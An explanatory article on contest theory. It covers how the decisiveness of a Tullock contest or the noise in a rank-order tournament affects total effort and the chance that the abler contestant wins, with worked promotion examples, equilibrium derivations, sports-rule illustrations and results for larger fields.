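# Total effort and the selection of the strongest contestant in contest design

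## What a contest designer wants and what decisiveness means

In economics, a contest is a competition in which contestants spend effort or money to win a prize and cannot recover it whether they win or lose, whereas in an ordinary auction only the winner pays. A rule determines who gets the prize. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists litigation, promotion within firms, research and development, elections, military conflict and sport as examples. Contest design is the study of how to set the rules, such as how many prizes to offer, whom to admit and how closely to measure performance. The designer, who might be an employer or a sports federation, may want contestants to exert effort and may also want the most able one to win. How strongly the result depends on performance rather than chance affects both the effort contestants make and the likelihood that the most able one wins.

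The models come from two literatures. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón traces the first to articles on rent-seeking by Gordon Tullock (1967 and 1980) and Anne Krueger (1974). Rent-seeking is spending meant to capture a privilege, such as an import licence, rather than to produce anything. The second, in labour economics, begins with *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* by Lazear and Rosen (1981).

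An office promotion has all the parts of a contest. Anna and Ben want the same post, and only one can have it. Both work long hours for a year. Their manager sees the results imperfectly and promotes one of them, and the other can't recover the hours spent.

### From effort to a chance of winning

To analyse the case, one needs a statement of how hours turn into chances. Economists call it the contest success function, which Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, define as the mapping from what all the participants do to each participant's probability of winning. The most common version is Tullock's. If Anna's effort is x and Ben's is y, Anna wins with probability

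p = x^r / (x^r + y^r),

and Ben wins with probability 1 − p. If neither makes any effort, each has an even chance. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, calls it the accuracy level and gives "discriminatory power" as another name for the same thing.

Suppose Anna's effort is 2 and Ben's is 1. Her chance of promotion then depends on r as follows.

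| Decisiveness r | Anna's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and the manager might as well toss a coin. At r = 1 Anna's chance of winning equals her share of total effort, two thirds, as if each unit of effort were a raffle ticket, so this case is called a lottery contest. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. Contestants still expend their effort whether they win or lose, but the highest effort, as *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) puts it, "wins with certainty", and contestants who tie for first place have equal chances.

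The pattern in the table is easier to see in odds. Anna's odds of beating Ben are (x/y)^r, so if she puts in twice his effort, her odds are 2^r to one. That is one to one at r = 0, two to one at r = 1, and four to one at r = 2. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so twenty hours against ten gives the same odds as two against one.

Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, recounts how Stergios Skaperdas derived Tullock's formula in 1996 from a few conditions: more effort always raises a contestant's chance of winning, equal efforts earn equal chances, multiplying all efforts by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, and the relative chances of any two contestants do not depend on who else takes part. The proof needs at least three contestants. Under these conditions, someone who makes no effort against an active rival can never win, so the formula fits badly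 where such a person can win, as with some offices. Yu's version allows for these cases by adding a constant, called a headstart, to each contestant's score.

In practice, designers adjust features of a contest that have a similar effect to changing the exponent. Sahm's examples include the number of jurors in a trial, the technical limits on racing cars and the size of the ball in table tennis, which the sport's international federation enlarged from 38 to 40 millimetres in October 2000. A larger ball slows the game, which leaves less to luck. An employer could lengthen the assessment period or ask a second manager for an opinion. Designers can also make a contest less decisive, and *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (Yan, 2024) considers one who deliberately misreads performance with some probability.

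A change in r treats both contestants alike, in the sense that if Anna and Ben swapped efforts, they would swap chances of winning. A handicap instead counts one contestant's effort for more than the other's, and a designer can combine it with any level of decisiveness.

### What contestants do in equilibrium

The efforts of 2 and 1 were assumed. In a real contest, people choose their efforts, and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant could do better by changing only their own choice.

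Suppose Anna and Ben each value the post at 100, measure effort in the same money and face a lottery contest (r = 1). Anna's average payoff is her chance of winning times 100, minus what she spends. If Ben spends 10, her best reply is to spend about 22. Ben's best reply to 22 is about 25, and Anna's best reply to 25 is also 25. She then wins half the time and has an average payoff of 25. Spending 35 would raise her chance of winning to 58% but lower her payoff to about 23, and spending 15 would lower it to 22.5. The pair (25, 25) is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only their own spending, whether or not they have done the algebra.

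This is an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each contestant picks one level of effort. An all-pay auction has no such equilibrium. If Ben were sure to choose an effort of 40, Anna would choose 41 and win. Ben would then prefer 42, or zero. Their efforts could climb towards 100, where one of them does better to drop to zero. The other can then win with a token effort, and the climb begins again. A mixed strategy can be stable. In a mixed strategy, a contestant draws the level of effort at random from a range, with probabilities that leave the rival no particular amount to outbid. Effort and the chance of winning then mean averages over the draws. Whether a given value of r produces pure or mixed strategies depends on how unequal the contestants are, so the formulas are left to the discussion of unequal contestants.

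### Tournaments in which luck is visible

In Tullock's function, chance is part of the rule that picks the winner, whereas in Lazear and Rosen's model it affects how much each worker produces. In their rank-order tournament, a worker's output is effort plus a random amount of luck. The employer sees only output, and the worker with the larger output wins, whatever the margin. Lazear and Rosen had executives in mind. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, and it is hard to believe that her skill tripled that day. They read the president's salary as a prize meant to make everyone below work for it. In their model, the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's drives effort, and the level of pay matters only for whether people enter.

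*How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) mentions several examples of luck, including researchers whose ideas arrive at random, salespeople who face swings in demand, and grant applicants who get different reviewers. In such a model, more noise makes the contest less decisive, as a lower r does. If the efforts are again 2 and 1, and each contestant's luck follows an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the harder worker wins 56% of the time. She wins 76% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and nearly always if it is 0.25.

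The two models are equivalent under certain conditions. Suppose that output is effort multiplied by luck rather than effort plus luck. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the logarithm of luck follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme values), the tournament is exactly Tullock's contest. Drugov and Ryvkin note that r is then the inverse of the scale of the noise, so halving the scale doubles r. They also caution against treating "noise" and "variance" as synonyms, because ranking distributions of different shapes by variance can give a different order from ranking them by the effort they induce. This problem does not arise under the usual assumption that the shape stays fixed and only the scale changes.

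The two models still differ in how they compare efforts. The additive model uses the difference, so 102 against 101 is the same as 2 against 1, while Tullock's uses the ratio. Which model is more accurate depends on the contest. Both can lack an equilibrium in pure strategies. Lazear and Rosen point out that theirs may not exist when luck plays too small a part.

### Total effort and selection efficiency

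Total effort is the sum of all contestants' efforts. In the promotion with efforts of 2 and 1, it is 3. It is the usual measure, but a sponsor who will build only the winning design may care only about the winner's effort. Sahm treats that objective separately.

A contest can select the strongest contestant only if contestants differ in ability. Lazear and Rosen begin with identical workers, who are equally likely to win in equilibrium, so there is no strongest worker to select. In contest models, ability is a lasting advantage that a contestant brings to the contest. It can be a lower cost of effort, as in the later part of Lazear and Rosen, a higher value placed on the prize, as in Sahm's model, or more output from the same effort. The first two are often equivalent up to a change of units. If the cost of effort is proportional to effort, a contestant who values the prize twice as highly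 makes the same choices as one whose effort costs half as much.

Selection efficiency is how well a contest selects able contestants. Ryvkin and Ortmann (2008), in *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, measure it mainly by the chance that the most able contestant wins. They also explore the winner's expected ability and expected rank, where 1 is the best rank. Below, selection efficiency means the chance that the most able contestant wins, unless another measure is named.

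With two contestants, the choice among the three objectives hardly matters, since all of them improve whenever the stronger contestant wins more often. With three contestants, it can matter a good deal. For example, suppose three contestants have abilities of 10, 9 and 2. Their chances of winning might be 60%, 20% and 20% under one selection rule, and 50%, 45% and 5% under another.

| Measure | First rule | Second rule |
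|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best wins | 60% | 50% |
| Winner's expected ability (abilities 10, 9, 2) | 8.2 | 9.15 |
| Winner's expected ability (abilities 10, 3, 2) | 7.0 | 6.45 |
| Winner's expected rank | 1.6 | 1.55 |

The first rule selects the best candidate more often, but it also selects the weakest a fifth of the time. If the second-best candidate is nearly as good as the best, the second rule selects a better winner on average. If the second-best candidate is mediocre, as in the third row, it does not, although its winner still has the better expected rank. Two designers can therefore disagree about which contest selects better if one needs the single best person, say for a post where only outstanding talent is useful, and the other mainly fears a bad appointment.

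### Effort as a good or as a cost

A sales manager wants her staff to sell, and a research agency wants its applicants to do research. Such designers run contests mainly to elicit total effort. Even they don't want unlimited effort, because it is a burden on the contestants. In Lazear and Rosen's model of the labour market, a firm whose prize gap induces too much effort loses its workers to a rival with a smaller gap.

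In rent-seeking, total effort is waste. When firms spend money to win a licence that would exist anyway, their spending adds nothing to the value available. School admissions can come close to this. In Yan's model, applicants are already well prepared, so further cramming doesn't improve their ability and only reveals who finds it easy. Yan therefore treats effort purely as a loss, to be weighed against the ability of those admitted. A lottery among qualified applicants would avoid all this effort but would not select the ablest among them. A race can be worse than wasteful if speed endangers outsiders, as many fear it does in the competition between AI developers.

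Two of Sahm's examples differ almost only in whether the designer wants the contestants to exert effort. A political party that holds a primary wants to select the best candidate and wants the rivals to spend little, so that money remains for the main campaign. The organiser of a qualifying competition in sport also wants to select the best athlete, but wants the athletes to exert themselves because a hard-fought event draws spectators and sponsors.

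Suppose that a more decisive rule gives the prize to the abler contestant more often. If it also raises total effort, the sports organiser gets both things he wants, but the party has to choose between a better candidate and a cheaper primary. If it lowers total effort, the party gets both, but the organiser has to choose between an abler winner and more effort. Whether a designer faces a trade-off, and between which goals, therefore depends on whether the designer wants more effort or less, as well as on how the contestants respond.

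### The direct and the indirect effect of decisiveness

A change in decisiveness affects who wins directly, by changing how the contest weighs given efforts, and indirectly, by changing the efforts that contestants choose. The indirect effect is the harder one to analyze.

In the earlier example, Anna's effort is 2 and Ben's is 1. We now assume that Anna is the abler contestant. Raising r from 1 to 2 lifts her chance of winning from 67% to 80% if neither of them reacts. But they will react. Ben might lose heart and cut his effort to 0.5, and Anna, facing less competition, might ease off to 1.5. Her chance would then be 90%, and total effort would fall from 3 to 2. Alternatively, the more decisive rule might spur Ben to raise his effort to 1.5 while Anna stays at 2. Total effort would then rise to 3.5, and her chance would be 64%, lower than the original 67%. These reactions are invented,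 and we have not yet shown whether either is an equilibrium. They do show that the direct effect of raising r is not enough to determine who wins more often. We also need to work out how much effort contestants of unequal ability choose at each level of r.

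## Two unequal contestants: how decisiveness moves effort and the winner

Suppose the promotion is worth 1 to Anna and w to Ben, where w lies between 0 and 1. If w = 0.5, Ben wants it half as much as Anna does. This is equivalent to his wanting it as much as she does but finding each hour of work twice as burdensome. Anna is the strong contestant and Ben the weak one, and both know w and the decisiveness r before they choose their efforts.

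Sahm's *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* uses this model and brings together results that other economists had proved for parts of the range of r. Nti's *Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations* (2004) finds the rule that draws the most effort from unequal contestants when both choose a fixed effort. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests* (2010), describes what happens when r is too high for both to choose a fixed effort. The relevant chapter was also published as a journal article, *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (2010).

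### Deriving the efforts

If Anna's effort is x, Ben's is y and Anna wins with probability p, her average payoff is p − x and Ben's is (1 − p)w − y. Each of them adds effort as long as a little more of it brings in more than it costs. Under Tullock's formula, a small extra unit of effort raises Anna's chance of winning by r·p(1 − p)/x. The prize is worth 1 to her and the unit costs 1, so she stops where

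x = r·p(1 − p).

An extra unit from Ben raises his chance by r·p(1 − p)/y, but the prize is worth only w to him, so he stops where

y = w·r·p(1 − p).

Economists call these two equations the first-order conditions. Dividing the second by the first gives y = wx, so Ben's effort is w times Anna's. Putting that ratio into Tullock's formula gives Anna's chance of winning,

p = 1/(1 + w^r),

and adding the two efforts gives total effort,

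x + y = r·w^r·(1 + w)/(1 + w^r)^2.

In a lottery contest (r = 1) with w = 0.5, Anna's effort is 0.222, Ben's is 0.111, and she wins two times in three. Ben's payoff is 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.111, or about 0.056. If he matched Anna's effort, he would win half the time, but his payoff would fall to 0.028. If he cut his effort to 0.05, his payoff would fall to 0.042.

Unlike in the earlier illustrations, the ratio of the two efforts does not depend on r. When r changes, Anna and Ben raise or lower their efforts in the same proportion, so the whole gain in selection from a higher r comes from the direct effect, in which the rule puts more weight on the same proportional lead. With w = 0.5, Anna puts in twice Ben's effort, so her chances at r = 0.5 and r = 1 are those in the earlier table.

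### Why total effort rises and then falls

Total effort can also be written as (1 + w) × r × p(1 − p). Here r reflects the reward for trying harder, since a more decisive rule makes the result depend more on effort. The term p(1 − p) measures how close the contest is. It equals 0.25 when the contestants have even chances, 0.16 when one of them wins 80% of the time, and 0.09 at 90%. Raising r increases the reward for effort but reduces p(1 − p), because the favourite wins more often.

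At r = 0 effort doesn't affect who wins, so nobody makes any. For small r the first factor dominates and total effort grows. At higher r the second factor can dominate and total effort falls, which is called the discouragement effect. Wang describes the weak contestant as first working harder in response to the competition and then working less. Because Ben is behind, an extra hour barely raises his chance of winning. Once he works less, an extra hour also helps Anna less, because she is already well ahead, so she works less too. In equilibrium both efforts fall by the same proportion.

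Inequality discourages the weaker contestant even when the rule stays the same. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) finds that if the favourite comes to value the prize more, the favourite works harder and the underdog works less, whereas if the underdog comes to value it more, both work harder. When Anna and Ben both valued the post at 100 in the lottery contest, each spent 25. If the post becomes worth 200 to Anna, she spends 44 and Ben spends only 22, although its value to him hasn't changed.

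Setting the derivative of total effort to zero shows where the two forces balance. Writing u for w^r, which is the ratio of Ben's chance to Anna's, Sahm gives the condition as

1 + u + (1 − u)·ln u = 0.

Its solution is u ≈ 0.214, whatever the value of w. Anna's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + u), or about 82%. So total effort grows with decisiveness until the favourite wins about 82% of the time, and then falls. The peak lies at r ≈ 1.54/ln(1/w), which is lower for a more unequal pair.

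This holds only if Ben is still willing to compete at that point.

### Three ranges of decisiveness

Ben can always stay at home and get nothing, so he will not accept a negative average payoff. Substituting his equilibrium effort into his payoff gives w(1 − p)(1 − rp), which is positive as long as r is less than 1/p. Since 1/p equals 1 + w^r, the limit is the value of r that solves

r = 1 + w^r.

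Up to this threshold, both contestants choose a fixed effort. The threshold is close to 2 for nearly equal contestants and close to 1 for very unequal ones. For w = 0.5 it is about 1.38.

Just above the threshold, Ben would make a loss at the efforts given by the formulas, so he would rather stay out. But if he were sure to stay out, Anna could win with a very small effort, and he would want to come back in. Wang found an equilibrium in which Anna still chooses a fixed effort and Ben randomises between staying out and making one particular effort. At r = 1.5 with w = 0.5, Anna's effort is 0.265. Ben competes 79% of the time with an effort of 0.167 and wins one in three of those contests, so his overall chance of winning is 26%. His average effort exactly equals the value to him of that chance. As r rises towards 2, Ben stays out more often. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally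 biased contests*, proved that the contest has only one equilibrium for each r up to 2.

Above r = 2, the outcome matches that of an all-pay auction. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, showed that an equilibrium with this outcome exists for a broad class of contest rules. In the two-person Tullock contest, every equilibrium above r = 2 has the same average efforts and chances of winning. In the all-pay auction, Ben never spends more than w because the post is worth only w to him, so Anna never needs to either. She draws her effort at random between 0 and w, with every amount equally likely. Ben stays out with probability 1 − w and otherwise draws his effort in the same way. When he takes part he wins half the time, so his overall chance of winning is w/2 and Anna's is 1 − w/2. Her average effort is w/2 and his is w²/2.

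A fully decisive rule therefore does not always pick the strong contestant. With w = 0.5, Anna wins an all-pay auction 75% of the time. If she and Ben kept their efforts fixed in a ratio of two to one, she would win almost every time once r was high enough. In the all-pay auction, the rule leaves nothing to luck, but the contestants' efforts are unpredictable, and Ben sometimes exerts more effort than Anna. This is why making the rule more decisive than r = 2 does not improve selection further.

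Anna's chance of winning rises until r = 2 and then stays constant. For every w below 1, total effort rises to a peak at or below the threshold, falls until r = 2, and then stays constant.

Above the threshold, Ben's average payoff is zero, so his average effort equals w times his chance of winning. Anna's average effort is still 1/w times his, so total effort equals (1 + w) times Ben's chance of winning. Each percentage point added to the chance that Anna, the stronger contestant, wins therefore lowers total effort by (1 + w)/100, which is 0.015 when w = 0.5.

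### Two worked examples

The table shows two pairs of contestants in all three ranges. Effort is in units of the prize's value to Anna, and is an average where a contestant randomises.

| Decisiveness r | w = 0.5: Anna wins | w = 0.5: total effort | w = 0.2: Anna wins | w = 0.2: total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.182 | 69% | 0.128 |
| 0.96 | 66% | 0.323 | 82% | 0.167 |
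| 1.383 | 72% | 0.416 | 89% | 0.133 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0.397 | 89% | 0.127 |
| 2 or more | 75% | 0.375 | 90% | 0.120 |

With w = 0.5, total effort rises until r reaches the threshold of about 1.38, where it peaks at 0.416 and turns down sharply. Anna wins only 72% of the time there, so discouragement has not yet outweighed the stronger incentive when Ben reaches the point of dropping out. With w = 0.2, total effort peaks at 0.167 when r is about 0.96, well below the threshold of about 1.16, and Anna wins 82% of the time. In this case, both contestants start cutting their efforts before Ben begins to stay out. Sahm puts the boundary between the two patterns at w ≈ 0.28.

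Going from the peak to an all-pay auction raises Anna's chance of winning from 72% to 75% in the first pair and reduces total effort by 10%. In the second pair, it raises her chance from 82% to 90% and reduces total effort by 28%. The next table makes the same comparison for other degrees of inequality.

| Ben's valuation w | r at the peak | Total effort at the peak | Anna wins at the peak | Total effort, all-pay auction | Anna wins, all-pay auction | Effort lost |
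|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 0.859 | 54.8% | 0.855 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.57 | 0.618 | 63.7% | 0.595 | 65% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.416 | 72.3% | 0.375 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.167 | 82.4% | 0.120 | 90% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.107 | 82.4% | 0.055 | 95% | 49% |

The trade-off between effort and selection is negligible for nearly equal contestants. As inequality grows, achieving the best possible selection sacrifices more effort, reaching half of all effort at w = 0.1. The improvement in selection also grows, from less than a third of a percentage point at w = 0.9 to nearly 13 points at w = 0.1. For each percentage point gained, the pairs with w = 0.5 and w = 0.2 both lose a little under 4% of their peak effort. Inequality mainly changes how much selection can improve and how decisive the contest must be before the trade-off begins.

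Economists once expected a rule more responsive to effort, such as the all-pay auction, to draw more of it. Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan (2012), in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, cite a 2002 result by Hanming Fang that a lottery contest with r = 1 draws more effort than an all-pay auction if the gap between the contestants is large enough, which here means w below about 0.41. The two examples fall on either side of that threshold. At r = 1, total effort is 0.333 for w = 0.5, less than the all-pay auction's 0.375, and 0.167 for w = 0.2, more than its 0.120. Epstein and colleagues then proved that if the designer can choose r freely, some value below 2 always draws more effort than the all-pay auction, however small the gap. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, explain why inequality reduces effort more in the all-pay auction. The gap between the contestants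 largely determines how hard they compete there, whereas effort in a lottery contest depends less on the gap because even a weak contestant's effort always gives it some chance of winning.

### What different designers should choose

The organiser of a qualifying competition in sport, who wants both effort and good selection, should raise r at least to the point where total effort peaks, because the two goals conflict only beyond it. With w = 0.5 the peak is at r = 1.38, and each further percentage point of selection lowers total effort by the same 0.015. An organiser who values each point equally should therefore go all the way to r = 2 if a point is worth more than 0.015 of total effort to her, and stay at the peak if it is worth less. Sahm allows that such a designer may choose a rule between the peak and 2, but that requires a different kind of preference, such as a fixed standard that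 the best athlete must win at least 74% of the time.

A party holding a primary wants good selection and little effort. These goals conflict only below the peak, where a more decisive rule improves selection but raises total effort. Past the peak, a more decisive rule improves selection and lowers effort, so the party should never stop between the peak and r = 2. Sahm shows that the party should also rule out the values below the peak at which total effort is higher than in an all-pay auction. With w = 0.5, total effort first reaches the all-pay level of 0.375 at r ≈ 1.18, where Anna wins 69% of the time. An all-pay auction produces the same total effort and picks her 75% of the time. With w = 0.2, the corresponding value is r ≈ 0.46, where Anna wins 68% of the time, against 90% in the all-pay auction.

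So the party chooses either a fairly random rule or a fully decisive one, and the more unequal the candidates, the wider the range of rules in between that it should avoid. If a party starts with a loose primary in which candidates spend little, and makes it slightly more decisive each time, spending will rise at first, and the party might give up on the reform before spending starts to fall.

For the sponsor who will build only the winning design, Sahm calculates the winner's expected effort by multiplying each contestant's average effort by their chance of winning and adding the two. This gives more weight to Anna, who wins more often, so the best rule is a compromise between maximising total effort and maximising her chance of winning. When w = 0.2, the winner's expected effort is highest at r ≈ 1.07, while total effort is highest at r ≈ 0.96. When w is above about 0.28, no compromise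 is needed because total effort and Anna's chance of winning are both maximised at the threshold.

This last result needs a qualification, because Sahm's measure understates the winner's expected effort when the contestants randomise. The measure is exact while they choose fixed efforts, but a contestant who randomises is more likely to win after drawing a high effort than after drawing a low one. In an all-pay auction the winner's effort is the higher of the two draws, which averages w/2 + w²/6. For w = 0.2 that is 0.107, less than the 0.121 available at r = 1.07, so the sponsor should still prefer the less decisive rule. For w = 0.5 it is 0.292, compared with 0.239 at the threshold. A sponsor who faces two moderately unequal designers, with w above roughly 0.28, would therefore do better with the all-pay auction, even though total effort is lower there.

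Wang shows that Ben's average payoff falls steadily until r reaches the threshold and is zero after that, so he always prefers a contest that leaves more to chance. Anna's preference depends on the size of her lead. When her lead is large (w = 0.2), she does best in the all-pay auction. Her payoff rises from 0.5 at r = 0 to 0.8 there, because she wins more often and soon has to spend less. When her lead is smaller (w = 0.5), her payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.44 near r = 1.2, as the contest becomes more strenuous, and then climbs back to 0.5, so she does as well in the all-pay auction as when the winner is chosen at random.

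Wang uses the model to interpret some sports rules that seem to sacrifice accuracy for no reason. The international table tennis federation shortened games from 21 points to 11, which gives luck more influence. According to Wang, China's dominance had left other teams with little incentive, and a less accurate format could encourage them and in turn push the Chinese team to work harder. In football, FIFA replaced replays of drawn matches with penalty shoot-outs, which are closer to a random draw. These cases illustrate the falling part of the curve but don't test it. Shorter matches and shoot-outs also save time, and Wang acknowledges that such rules have other justifications.

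### How far the model reaches

The calculation assumes the designer must treat both contestants alike. According to Ewerhart, a designer who can also choose the best handicap always prefers a higher r, so the curve falls only when the designer cannot use handicaps.

The peak in total effort also depends on one contestant being stronger and on both knowing it. If the post were worth 1 to each of them, total effort would be r/2, which rises to 1 at r = 2 with no earlier peak. Ben loses heart because he knows he is behind, and Anna eases off because she knows it too. Two new colleagues who have never seen each other's work would lack that knowledge, so a more decisive rule need not discourage either of them in the same way.

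Assuming that costs are proportional to effort affects the numbers on the curve more than its shape. Suppose instead that the tenth hour of overtime is harder than the first, and that the cost of effort is its square. If we measure contestants' costs rather than their hours, this is the same contest with r/2 in place of r, so every value of r in the examples doubles. With w = 0.5, the peak moves from 1.38 to about 2.77. A designer who knew the formula but misjudged the costs could easily set r on the wrong side of the peak. Rising marginal costs can have further effects in large fields. In the model of *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026), under some conditions, the effort lost when people drop out exceeds the extra effort of those who stay in.

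The thresholds also apply only to a single contest for a single prize. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two unequal rivals who fight several Tullock battles at once, for a prize that depends on how many battles each wins. With n battles, they show that an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists for r up to 2/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three battles. A rule that would be mild in a single contest may therefore fall outside the range where the simple formulas are known to work when the rivals meet in several battles.

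## Noisy rankings, larger fields and hidden ability

The model in which total effort rose and then fell assumed Tullock's formula, two contestants and a gap in ability that both knew about. We can change these assumptions one at a time to see which ones the trade-off depends on.

### A known gap with normally distributed luck

We now replace Tullock's formula with the rank-order tournament of Lazear and Rosen, which adds luck to output. Suppose that Anna's ability exceeds Ben's by D and that both know it. The post is worth 1 to each of them, and an effort of e costs e²/2. The difference between their luck follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so a smaller s means a more decisive contest. The numbers below are illustrative.

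If Anna's effort is x and Ben's is y, she wins unless his luck beats hers by more than her lead of D + x − y. An extra hour of work changes the result only if the two outputs would otherwise have been almost level. The likelihood of such a near-tie is the height of the bell curve at the point where luck exactly cancels Anna's lead. It is the same for both contestants, because a near-tie for her is also a near-tie for him. Since the marginal cost of effort is e, both choose the same effort, their efforts cancel out of the comparison, and Anna's lead is simply D. This gives

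e = φ(D/s)/s,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Anna wins with probability Φ(D/s), where Φ is the corresponding cumulative probability. For D = 1 the results are as follows.

| Spread of luck s | Anna wins | Effort of each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.242 | 0.484 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.108 | 0.216 |

Effort peaks at s = D, where Anna wins 84% of the time whatever the size of the gap. The figure was about 82% in the Tullock contest, provided that Ben was still willing to compete. Better selection also reduces effort at a similar rate in both models. Going from s = 1 to s = 0.5 adds nearly 14 percentage points to Anna's chance of winning and removes 55% of the effort, or about 4% of peak effort for each point. Unlike in the Tullock contest, Ben works exactly as hard as Anna. Both work less when a near-tie becomes unlikely.

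The formula only guarantees that neither contestant gains from a small change in effort, but in an equilibrium neither can gain from a large change either. If s is above about 0.49, each contestant's payoff has a single peak whatever the gap, so all three rows of the table are equilibria. With D = 1, the formula still gives an equilibrium until s falls to about 0.33. At s = 0.3, it gives both of them almost no effort. If Ben raised his effort to 1.16 while Anna's stayed the same, he would win the post 70% of the time, at an effort cost of 0.67.

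If the gap is smaller than about 0.49, the efforts at s = D are not an equilibrium, because Ben would gain by changing his effort. Total effort is then still rising when the equilibrium in fixed efforts no longer exists, as it was for nearly equal contestants in Tullock's model.

### When neither knows who is abler

Now suppose that Anna and Ben are new colleagues, and neither knows their own ability or the other's. Their abilities come independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To Anna, both abilities are therefore additional sources of luck.

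If each person's luck has a standard deviation of 2, each exerts an effort of 0.126 and the abler one wins 65% of the time. When the standard deviation is 1, effort is 0.199 and the abler one wins 75% of the time, and when it is 0.5, the figures are 0.252 and 85%. Reducing luck over this range raises both effort and the abler one's chance of winning, so there is no longer a trade-off between the two goals.

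The two colleagues' ignorance of the gap is only part of the explanation. If they learned the gap before choosing their efforts, an unequal pair would work less and a close pair would work more. With these costs, average effort over all possible pairs would be the same as when the gap is unknown, as long as each person's luck had a standard deviation of at least 0.35, so that the equilibrium holds for every gap. An employer who applies one rule to many promotions might therefore find that a more precise rule raises average effort, even though it discourages the most unequal pairs.

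### Larger fields with effort held fixed

Most contests have more than two entrants. In *Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (2006), an earlier version of their 2008 article, Ryvkin and Ortmann calculated or simulated results for fields of up to 256 players. They assumed that everyone always performs at full strength, as Olympic athletes presumably do, so their results show only how the rules directly affect who wins.

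They compared three formats. In a one-shot contest, everyone performs once and the best performance wins. A knockout pairs the players at random and eliminates the losers, round by round. In a round-robin, everyone meets everyone else, the player with the most wins takes the prize, and a random draw settles ties. Each performance is the player's ability plus a new draw of normally distributed luck.

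Ryvkin and Ortmann also varied the shape of the ability distribution while keeping its standard deviation at 1. Besides the normal distribution, they used a uniform distribution, in which every ability within a range is equally likely, and a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are much more able than the rest. The next table gives the chance that the most able player wins when the standard deviation of luck is also 1.

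| Abilities | Format | 4 players | 8 players | 16 players | 128 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One-shot | 58% | 46% | 37% | 22% |
| Normal | Knockout | 60% | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| Normal | Round-robin | 60% | 55% | 55% | 68% |
| Uniform | One-shot | 58% | 42% | 28% | 6% |
| Uniform | Knockout | 60% | 45% | 31% | 8% |
| Uniform | Round-robin | 59% | 49% | 40% | 19% |
| Pareto | One-shot | 50% | 46% | 48% | 69% |
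| Pareto | Knockout | 51% | 49% | 54% | 73% |
| Pareto | Round-robin | 51% | 56% | 68% | 85% |

With uniform abilities, a larger field always makes it harder for the best player to win, because more opponents are nearly as good. With Pareto abilities, as the field grows, the one-shot contest first becomes worse at selecting the best player and then much better. A larger field brings more opponents who might win by luck, but it also tends to widen the gap in ability between the best player and the second best. Once that gap is large compared with the effect of luck, further entrants barely reduce the best player's chance of winning. The normal distribution's tail is too thin to produce this improvement. A value more than three standard deviations above the mean is ten times as likely under the Pareto distribution as under the normal one.

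The round-robin with normal abilities also dips and recovers, but for a different reason. In the other two formats, a single bad performance is usually enough for the best player to miss the prize, whereas in a round-robin she can lose several matches and still come first. Her closest rivals also take points from each other. However, a round-robin with 128 players needs 8,128 matches, while a knockout needs only 127. With four players, the knockout does at least as well as the round-robin.

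Ryvkin and Ortmann found that in very large round-robins there is a range in which more luck raises the best player's chance of winning, even though nobody changes their effort. This happens because the players ranked below her upset one another more often than they upset her. The effect begins somewhere between 64 and 128 players with Pareto abilities, and between 128 and 256 with normal abilities. More luck hurts the best player in small round-robins, and it always does in the one-shot contest and the knockout.

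Some organisers don't want the favourite to win too reliably. The Four Hills ski-jumping competition used to send the 30 best of 50 jumpers to the next round. It then began pairing jumpers at random and advancing the 25 winners and the five best losers. In 2005 the new format eliminated the four top-ranked jumpers.

Ryvkin (2010), in *The selection efficiency of tournaments*, evaluated the same three formats by the quality of the winner. Larger fields raise the winner's average ability however ability is distributed, although they often lower the chance that the winner is the best person in the field. Both can happen because the best of 128 people is usually much abler than the best of four, but the people who might beat her are usually much abler too.

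### Larger fields when contestants choose their effort

*Hierarchies and Promotions in Political Institutions* (2025) adds the choice of effort. A party leader, say, considers n politicians for one post and sees only what each achieves, which is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. The leader wants to promote the ablest, so the politicians work to appear abler than they are. This misleads nobody, because the leader expects the effort and allows for it, and everyone works equally hard. But anyone who stopped working would look worse than the rest.

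A politician wins if she beats her best rival, so only that rival's result matters to her. In a larger field, the best rival's result is likely to be exceptionally good, and hers is less likely to be close to it. Extra work then changes the outcome less often, so each politician works less. The exception is that each works as hard in a field of three as in a field of two. The better of two rivals tends to do better than a single rival, which weakens the incentive to work, but his result is also easier to predict, which strengthens it, and the two effects cancel.

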